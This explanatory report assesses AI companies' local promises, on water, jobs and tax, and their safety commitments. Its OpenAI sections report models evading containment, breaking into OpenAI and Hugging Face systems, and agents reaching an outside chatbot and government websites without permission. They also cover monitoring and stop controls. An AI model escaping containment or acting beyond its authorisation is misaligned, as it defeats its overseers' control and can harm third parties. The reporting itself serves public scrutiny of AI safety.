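Public pressure had some effect. In June xAI committed to restarting construction of the wastewater plant by the first quarter of 2027, according to Wastewater Digest, and it repeated the commitment in a letter in September. On 20 November city officials confirmed that work would resume in January, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*, which uses a newer name for the company.

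xAI has broken its promise to have the water recycling plant ready in autumn 2026, though it may still build the plant later. It has asked the utility for up to 3.7 million gallons of drinking water a day across its two Memphis sites, and the second site would not use the recycled water even if the plant were running. Anthropic, which uses Colossus 1, made no promise to Memphis about the plant.

### How much strain do data centres put on local water?

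Data centres account for very little of America's water use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 17 billion gallons on site in 2023 and could consume nearly 33 billion by 2028, according to Latitude Media. The higher figure is about 1% of the water Americans use on their lawns.

Local effects vary enormously. Cooley and Shimabuku found that 65 large data centres around the world withdrew between 270 and 3.9 million gallons of water a day. The median was 121,000 gallons, about what 400 American households use at 300 gallons each, and the highest figure was equivalent to 13,000 households. Industry groups often cite a 2024 study from Virginia to say that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku object that large data centres withdraw far more than most commercial buildings, take most of it in the hottest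 weeks and return much less to the sewers.

The size of the local system matters as much as the size of the data centre. Microsoft's Phoenix sites withdrew 259 million gallons in a year, as much as about 2,400 households use, in a metropolitan area of some five million people. Google used roughly twice as much in The Dalles, nearly two-fifths of the city's water. Phoenix has the more serious shortage, but in The Dalles a single company's plans can determine how big a reservoir the city needs.

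In Memphis the main danger is to water quality. A layer of clay protects the aquifer from polluted groundwater above it, but researchers have found six breaches in the clay and suspect 36 more. Heavy pumping near a breach can pull pollution down into the drinking water. One of the utility's wells is near coal ash ponds that contain arsenic, so where the utility pumps may matter more than how much water xAI uses.

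Portland State University (2026) says the risk is highest where data centres that use a lot of water are multiplying in basins whose water is already overcommitted, or where nobody has up-to-date figures on how much is available. More companies are building in dry places. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of the data centres built or planned since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. Half of Microsoft's water withdrawals worldwide come from such areas.

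A data centre is unlikely to strain the local water supply if it uses closed-loop cooling in a wet region or runs almost entirely on recycled water, as Microsoft's sites in Singapore do. Google designed its new site at Horndal in Sweden for air cooling after residents worried about a nearby lake, according to PPC Land. The dry Arizona cities of Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale have stopped relying on companies to choose to save water. They have capped industrial water use and require developers to secure extra supplies of their own.

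## Have they delivered the local jobs and tax revenue they promised?

The companies have rarely promised a specific number of jobs, so they have few job promises to break. Microsoft and Anthropic both forecast thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, which is roughly what large sites seem to provide. Independent studies find that data centres create some local jobs, mostly in cities, but far fewer than the biggest claims suggest. For some counties, the tax revenue is worth far more than the jobs. But many states give up large amounts of sales tax to attract data centres, and Microsoft's promise about property tax doesn't cover that loss.

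### Which jobs count

Companies and officials use the word "jobs" for at least four things:

- Construction jobs last only while somebody is building or expanding the site.
- Permanent jobs are those of the operator's own staff, such as technicians and engineers.
- Contractors' jobs, such as guarding, cleaning and maintaining the site, are also on the premises but with other employers. A company can include them in its total or leave them out.
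- "Supported" jobs are elsewhere in the economy. They come from an economic model and not from anybody's payroll.

Building a data centre employs many more people than running one. Meta's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 workers at the peak of construction and has created more than 300 operating jobs, according to a magazine excerpt from a report by the economists Bahar and Wright. Meta and its contractors invested more than $2.5 billion in the site, or about $8 million for each operating job.

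*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that models increase these numbers by adding indirect jobs, which are at the data centre's suppliers, and induced jobs, which come from spending by the data centre's and suppliers' workers. In an invented example, a data centre employs 300 people and spends $80 million a year with local suppliers. If the model assumes five supplier jobs per $1 million, it adds 400 indirect jobs. If it also assumes that every ten of those 700 workers support four jobs in shops and restaurants, it adds 280 induced jobs, for a total of 980.

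Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, uses a model of this kind. In the year to June 2025, companies that claimed its tax exemption reported 9,395 jobs, and the state estimated that these jobs and related construction supported another 22,107, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). That is a total of 3.4 jobs for every one the companies reported, a ratio that would turn 600 permanent jobs into about 2,000. The state did not check the companies' figures.

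Multipliers have a real basis, because data centres do buy things from local firms, but these models count gross jobs. If a technician leaves a local hospital for the data centre, the model records a new job even if the hospital never fills the old one. The economist Michael Hicks objects in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that the method assumes every job opening at a data centre is an extra job for the region.

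### One permanent job per megawatt

The Democratic senators who investigated seven companies' electricity costs also asked the companies about jobs. Several refused to give full figures for permanent staff. The few that answered reported about one permanent job per megawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*. At that rate, a 100 MW data centre, which uses about as much electricity as 100,000 homes, would employ about 100 permanent staff.

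By contrast, *The Error of Generalizing Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts* (2026) reports that a model by the Brazilian consultancy FGV Projetos puts the number of permanent positions from a 100 MW AI data centre at 1,860. Two companies, one of them a data centre developer, commissioned that estimate. The two figures may be compatible, since the larger one presumably includes jobs supported outside the data centre, but a town that hears only the larger one will expect far too many jobs on site.

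One job per megawatt may also be too high an estimate for the largest sites. Meta originally forecast about 500 permanent jobs at Hyperion in Louisiana. The campus should eventually use 4,500 MW, according to InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *TIME* magazine's story on the Senate report. If Meta's original forecast holds, Hyperion would have one job for every nine megawatts.

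The refusals matter more than the exact ratio, because a company knows how many people it employs at a site and competitors would learn little from the number. According to InternetUA, the Senate report also found that developers emphasise construction jobs when seeking tax breaks.

### Two sites where the company gave a number

Older projects show that a company can meet a jobs promise if it promises little. When Facebook, now Meta, announced a data centre in Prineville, Oregon, in 2010, it forecast at least 35 full-time jobs, plus some contractors. Within a few years well over 100 people worked there, counting contractors, so Facebook seems to have comfortably met its forecast.

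When the data centre company Switch announced a campus near Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 2015, it promised 1,000 jobs within ten years. Michigan exempted data centre equipment from sales and use tax to attract it. By 2022, Switch itself employed only a few dozen people there. The shortfall was smaller than that of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which had promised Wisconsin up to 13,000 jobs.

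Neither promise was part of the 2026 pledges, and two sites are too few to estimate how often companies keep such promises. But the two cases suggest why companies avoid committing to a number in the newer pledges.

### What happens to employment after a data centre opens

Counting only the people who work at a data centre misses the jobs it creates or displaces elsewhere. Economists have tried to measure the whole effect by comparing places that got a data centre with places that didn't.

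*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) followed American counties before and after their first data centre opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by an average of 0.9% in the first three years and about 3.5% in the longer term. The gain was about 4.1% in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones. Rural data centres often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialised services from outside, according to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*, although the study found a small fall in rural unemployment.

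These percentages are surprisingly large. In a metropolitan county with 100,000 jobs, 4.1% would be 4,100 jobs, many times what most data centres employ. Data centres could have created some of those jobs indirectly, but companies may also choose counties that were going to grow anyway.

In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) first reported a similar result, a 4 to 5% rise in total private employment, from a sample of about 770 data centres. They have since expanded the sample to about 1,500 and revised their findings. They now compare places where companies built a data centre with places where they announced one but cancelled it, which should remove much of the difference between places that attract data centres and places that don't. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56% in data processing and, mainly around hyperscalers' sites, by 43% in telecommunications.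 Both industries are small in most counties, so these increases amount to only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5%.

The revised study has the better comparison group, but it includes only 52 cancelled projects. Brookings, the research institute that published the summary, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though the finding does not make them look good.

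In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem differently. They predicted where data centres would grow by combining the growth of data centres abroad with local conditions that existed long before the boom, such as how close a county was to old long-distance fibre lines. When a county's data centre revenue rose by a factor of about 2.7, its total employment between 1995 and 2020 grew by an extra 3.9%. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6% and they could no longer rule out a true effect of zero. Data-processing jobs still rose clearly.

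In Texas, Hicks found no statistically significant effect on employment in the information industries, which include data centres. He found about 195 extra jobs in non-residential construction for each data centre that opened. He notes that technology firms may be moving workers from telecommunications into data processing, which would add jobs in one official category and remove them from another.

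The broad studies disagree about the total, mostly because they differ on which places make a fair comparison. They agree more closely that a rural county should not expect a data centre to transform its labour market. That is a problem for the industry, because the largest AI campuses need a lot of land and power, and many are going to rural areas. Nearly all the evidence is about older, smaller data centres, though, and a campus under construction for ten years could employ more builders for longer than any site in these studies.

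### Why sales tax exemptions can cost more than property tax breaks

A property tax abatement reduces a company's local tax on its land, buildings and sometimes equipment, usually for a fixed number of years. A sales tax exemption lets the company buy equipment without paying sales tax. States usually grant the exemption, even where counties and cities lose part of the revenue.

The exemption matters more for a data centre than for most businesses because so much of the cost is equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. Graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, make up about 39% of the cost of an average one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to InternetUA's account of the Senate report. Virginia's exemption also covers replacement equipment. The state's officials still use five years as a rule of thumb for replacing data centre equipment, although more companies are keeping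 theirs longer.

Georgia DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), which summarises research by the University of Georgia, describes a typical complex near Atlanta with three buildings and a total value of more than $2 billion. Local governments would waive $5.9 million of its $33.6 million annual property tax bill and collect the rest. Suppose that $1.2 billion of the complex is equipment exempt from a 6% sales tax, and that the company replaces all of it every five years. The sales tax exemption would then save the company $72 million each time, or an average of $14.4 million a year, which is more than twice the property tax break.

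States have repeatedly underestimated how fast the cost of these tax exemptions would grow. In 2023 Texas expected its exemption to cost about $130 million in 2025, but two years later it put the figure above $1 billion, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). Georgia raised its estimate for the 2026 financial year by 664%, to $2.5 billion, of which local governments are expected to lose $1.1 billion. AutoInformed reports the Georgia figures from a study by Good Jobs First, a group that monitors business subsidies and often criticises them. In Illinois, the number of exempt projects rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

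Most outsiders can't work out what subsidies a particular company received. Good Jobs First found that 36 states have subsidies designed for data centres, but only 11 of those states name the recipients, according to Business Report's *State subsidies for data centers are often concealed*. News From The States reports that fourteen states do not disclose how much revenue they lose. Virginia publishes totals, but its law forbids officials to release figures that would identify a company.

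### What does Georgia pay for each permanent job?

Georgia's exemption cost the state $474.2 million in the 2025 financial year. The university researchers estimated that 70% of the state's data centres would have come without it. On that basis, the exemption produced 8,505 construction jobs, 1,641 operating jobs and $41.5 million in extra state tax.

The auditors put the cost per job at $42,646. They subtracted the extra tax from the lost revenue, which left $432.7 million, and divided that by all 10,146 jobs. But five in six of those are construction jobs. Dividing by the operating jobs alone gives about $264,000 per job for one year, while the average operating job brought in about $90,000 of labour income.

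This is a harsh way to count, because construction workers benefit too and some of the equipment was for sites that had barely started hiring. But it is still the right figure to compare with a promise of permanent jobs. The exemption may still be worth having, since the researchers credit it with adding more than $1.2 billion to the state's economy. Most of that money goes to companies and workers, though, and the state recovered only about nine cents of every dollar it gave up.

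The result depends heavily on the 30%. Based on a 2019 review by the legislature's auditors, Virginia assumes that 90% of its data centre investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, and concludes that the exemption pays for itself. It expects investments from the 2024 and 2025 financial years to bring in $5.3 billion in state and local tax over five-year periods, compared with the $3.2 billion in sales tax it waived.

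If Georgia's 30% applied in Virginia, the exemption would have attracted only about $1.6 billion of that revenue. Virginia would also have waived about $2.3 billion it could have collected from companies that were coming anyway, so it would have lost money. By this arithmetic, the exemption pays for itself only if at least 38% of the investment depends on it.

Nobody can observe where a company would have built under different tax laws. Bahar and Wright suspect that tax breaks rarely decide where hyperscalers build, because incentives are worth only about 2% of construction investment in the counties where they operate, and power, land and fibre matter more. But a tax break of that size might well decide between two equally suitable sites in neighbouring states. If so, a state would take a bigger risk by ending its exemption alone than by ending it at the same time as every other state.

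### When a county does very well

Loudoun County in northern Virginia is the best example of data centres providing local revenue. It has more of them than anywhere else in the world, and they pay it several hundred million dollars a year in tax. In 2024 the legislature's auditors found that data centres supplied about 31% of local revenue in the Virginia locality that depended on them most. Loudoun has cut its property tax rate by about a third since the early 2010s, although rising house prices also helped.

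Data centres suit a county's budget because they contain a lot of taxable property and add no pupils to its schools. Virginia counties can tax computer equipment every year as business property, even though the companies paid no sales tax when they bought it. The state and its counties can therefore view the same data centre very differently. Of the $5.3 billion that Virginia expects to collect, $3.6 billion will go to local governments and $1.7 billion to the state. The state's share is well below the value of the sales tax exemption, most of which comes out of state revenue.

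Loudoun's success is hard to copy. It had dense fibre networks, a skilled workforce and a long head start, and other counties now compete by offering tax abatements. Loudoun's budget also depends on companies continuing to replace old equipment, which loses taxable value quickly. A county that waives most of the property tax on a single campus to attract it could get the noise and the power lines but little of the revenue. Georgia's example suggests that an abatement need not be so damaging, since local governments there would still collect 83% of the property tax.

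### Microsoft's promise on property tax

If the Georgia complex is a guide, Microsoft's promise not to ask for lower property tax rates could be worth about $6 million a year to the communities around one large site.

Under its promise, Microsoft can still use state sales tax exemptions, which are often worth more. The promise also covers only tax rates, and a property tax bill depends just as much on the property's assessed value. Microsoft could therefore argue for a lower assessment without breaking its promise. AJC reports that critics have accused Fulton County in Georgia of undervaluing data centres and other expensive buildings. Microsoft also did not offer to give up reductions that towns had already granted.

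Outsiders can check part of this promise because councils often have to approve abatements in public, so a new one for Microsoft would be strong evidence of a breach. A private request that a town refused would be harder to discover, especially if officials had signed a confidentiality agreement. Microsoft told the Senate investigators that it would stop requiring such agreements from local governments, and Amazon announced a similar policy. According to InternetUA, Google and Meta would not give up the agreements. No breach by Microsoft has come to light, but it has had few new negotiations that would test the promise, so the verdict is "too early to judge".

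Yue and Zeng report that Maine's governor signed a law in 2026 that bars data centres from state tax incentives. Brookings reports that Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma are reconsidering their tax incentive programmes.

### Training

The companies most often address local jobs by promising training, as Microsoft, OpenAI and the signatories of the White House pledge all did. Judging the results would require knowing how many local people finished a course, how many of them then got jobs, and how long they kept them. None of these companies seems to have published all of these figures for its data centre communities.

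The companies have made much larger promises to people whose work AI may change or replace. In 2025, Microsoft set out to help 20 million people earn AI credentials within two years, and OpenAI said it would certify 10 million Americans by 2030. Neither deadline has passed. Both promises count certificates, and a company can issue as many of those as it likes, so meeting the targets would not show whether the training leads laid-off workers to another job.

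## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

More safety promises than local ones have come due, because the oldest safety promises date from 2023. AI companies have mostly published the safety documents they promised, though some were late. They have a weaker record on promises that would have required them to give up computing power or stop work, and they rewrote several of these. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their most capable models, and OpenAI did so while a written promise applied.

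### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple signed a year later. The companies promised to let people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming), to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, and to protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

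In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched what the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each indicator was met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on only 76%, largely because the commitments were worded so vaguely, and the whole team settled the rest.

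The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average of 22.9% given in one passage of the paper can't be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average could not have been higher than 21%.

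A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't prove a breach. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Most of the zeros are therefore closer to "untestable" than to "broken". Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves.

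Some of the scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

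The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. The companies scored much lower on work that customers rarely see. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government.

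### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The companies' next joint promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. Each framework would set the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level.

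METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework by March 2025.

| When the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Between the two summits | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Only a draft by the deadline | xAI |
| Not in METR's count | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

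Some of the last eight may have published documents that METR did not count as frameworks, but on this evidence most of them broke the promise.

The three leading labs had already done what they promised in Seoul before they promised it. In a progress report before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) cited the framework it had published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. The promise probably had more effect on Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published their frameworks in the last week or so before the deadline.

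A published framework can still be weak. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, graded companies' safety work more broadly in July and December 2025, and its highest grade both times was a C+. Neither exercise measured whether companies kept their promises, so a company with a low score may still have done everything it promised.

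### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was unusually specific for the field, because it named a quantity, a baseline and a period.

Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* magazine, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

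OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before. But the original promise was narrower, because it was for research on controlling future systems, while "safety efforts" could include filtering the output of today's chatbots.

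The fairest verdict is "quietly changed". The four-year period runs until July 2027, and OpenAI has published no figures showing how much computing power it has used to meet the promise. The original promise should also have become easier to keep, because 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023 would be a small part of what it has now.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for "all new significant model public releases". On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report.

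Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and test results, on 16 April and more detail later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

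The promise set no deadline, so "partly kept" is the right verdict. But calling the model "experimental" is a poor excuse for the delay. The public could already use it, and if it had been dangerous, people would have been exposed to it for three weeks before outsiders could read about the tests.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI brought a draft framework to the Paris summit. The draft applied only to future models that were "not currently in development", and xAI promised a finished version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025.

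xAI published nothing by that date. It then released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July, and published the finished framework on 20 August. xAI has given no known public explanation for the delay.

xAI broke its promise, although it did deliver in the end. The delay mattered more than a late document usually would, because the company released its most capable model during the gap.

### Anthropic's changing policy

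Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other lab had a comparable document. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be. Anthropic promised to have the protections for each level ready before it trained or released a model that needed them, and to pause if they were not ready.

Keeping the promise first became burdensome in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with the third level of protections, which meant filters on dangerous questions and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, so in this respect it did more than the promise required.

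Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed what the third level required. The earlier version covered theft of the weights by the company's own employees, but the new one excluded employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights, who are among the people best placed to steal them. Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's revision history, but it probably already knew that the model would need the third level. Under the original wording, Anthropic partly kept its promise.

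Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, even if competitors did not stop. It told *TIME* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. It kept a narrower commitment to delay if it believes it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

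Nothing public shows that the old promise had required Anthropic to act by February, so Anthropic openly rewrote the promise rather than breaking it. It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have broken the old promise since then. It has trained more capable models, but outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards would have met a standard it no longer applies. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain a similar promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous. But those commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so a company can raise one without breaking the promise.

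Critics have accused Anthropic of breaking another promise, but the case is weaker. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, lists a promise that Anthropic "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities" and contrasts it with the company's claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised "the industry bar for intelligence". In 2023, Anthropic publicly said only that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, a wish about the whole field that gives outsiders nothing to measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now openly defends staying near the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices, and accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026).

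### Should a company be able to rewrite its own promise?

Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks. The oldest date from 2023, when nobody had much experience testing models for dangerous abilities. A company that kept to its first guesses could spend heavily on the wrong precautions and miss new dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it keeps for legal purposes, says that OpenAI's voluntary framework will continue to evolve alongside it, partly because the voluntary framework is meant to advance the science and can go beyond what the law requires.

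Events in 2026 support this argument. OpenAI has had 10,000 AI agents work together on a single mathematical problem, and it argues that research can involve much larger groups of agents than any product it sells. A 2023 framework designed mainly to judge whether a model was safe to release would offer little guidance on such an experiment.

The reply is that a promise isn't binding if whoever made it can rewrite it. The house buyer in Schelling's example could convince the seller only because he could not cancel his bet. A lab that can lower its own threshold is like a buyer who can cancel, and everyone who relies on the threshold knows it. Competition makes this worse. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be sensible for one company, but if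 every company adopts the same clause, the least careful one can give all the others grounds to loosen their rules.

Both arguments are right about some revisions, and the timing of a change is often the best clue to which applies. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that scores above 20% on a test of hacking ability, then decides the test is flawed and raises the limit to 30%. If it has no model anywhere near 20% yet, it may simply have learned something. If its new model has already scored 25%, raising the limit has the same effect as breaking the promise, even if the test really was flawed. Outsiders rarely know when a company saw its results, so they have reason to be suspicious of any loosening shortly before a release. A company could avoid the problem by applying the old rule to every model already in training.

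Loosening a promise is also more serious than tightening one, because it takes back something that others may have relied on and that the company may already have received credit for.

### What OpenAI promised about its most dangerous models

OpenAI's 2026 rewrite came at an awkward moment, because the company had just reached the most demanding part of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the lower level, "High", until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal safety group advises on what counts as sufficient, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

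In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

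This was a serious failure, but it is not clear that it broke the promise about Critical models. The main model involved was an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and the company had not classified any model as Critical by then. The incident shows a weakness in such promises. The strongest precautions apply only after the company recognises how dangerous a model is, which may be too late.

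In the same month, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to a *Financial Times* report. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI weakened its ability to carry out the framework when it most needed that ability, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the report is right.

### OpenAI's pauses

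The promise about Critical models became relevant in August, when OpenAI found early signs that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model and delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced further safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which linked them to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. It had also started monitoring all of Astra's tool use, and now required the same monitoring when training any model at least as capable as Sol.

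Constantin reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. A 50-day training run would take about 60 days if the same chips also did the monitoring. That is a considerable burden for a company short of chips, and it continues after the pause is over.

On the same day, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. It still applied the existing framework to the model, although the timing of the rewrite had raised the suspicion that it wanted to escape its promise. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level, and that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI made this classification when it could have waited for new rules or argued that the evidence was unclear.

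The safeguards soon failed to stop an AI agent in training from finding a way to reach an outside chatbot over the internet on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's account. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

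OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it said it was delaying this new version of the model because its researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

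The pauses may have been self-interested. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and it had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, so it had good reason to look careful. It might also have stopped training just to protect its own systems. But it lost time and computing power whatever its motives, and a promise is supposed to work even when the company making it has mixed motives.

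It is fairest to say that OpenAI partly kept its promise about Critical models. It added safeguards during development, slowed down and accepted higher running costs. But the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and an agent got out three weeks after OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, although the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July incident.

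### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models by 23 October, after tightening security and barring the models from the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It set out its new practices on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass a safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it for ordinary work, and another before the public can. OpenAI says it may stop training a model or decide not to release it if there isn't enough evidence that it is safe.

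Some of these rules are much more precise than the old ones. OpenAI has a central system that should cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the system had existed in September, it could have saved most of the two and a half hours, provided somebody gave the order. OpenAI also has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of its containment, so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

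An outsider could judge a claim such as "35 seconds" if OpenAI published the records or let someone else run the test. OpenAI has a policy of disclosing incidents. Any employee can propose one for publication, and the internal safety group settles disagreements. That is better than leaving the decision to the team responsible for the failure, but the company still decides what the public learns. These promises are only a few weeks old, so it is too early to judge them.

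OpenAI has been more cautious about promising safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers "should" have to write structured safety documents before continuing to train a frontier model with reinforcement learning. But it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Because an aspiration has no deadline, no one can check whether OpenAI has met this one until the company turns it into a rule.

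### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The danger is that models could improve faster than people can check them. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, because the threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it.

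The early announcement counts a little in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted to avoid the consequences could have waited until the speed-up was undeniable. But METR had published its own estimate of the acceleration five days before, which would have made silence awkward. Investors may also welcome news that a company's research is speeding up, and leaving an important risk out of a share prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

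To keep its promise, the company has to announce that a threshold has been met and then act on it. A few weeks is too short a time to judge how it has acted.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The announcement was part of a sequel to Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

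The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no safety or security incident was behind the decision, which makes it different from OpenAI's September pause.

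Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would give up almost half of that lead. Anthropic could lose less ground than that, because it can use the time to prepare a better training run and its rival may be slowing down too. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work, which could set it back more than the delay.

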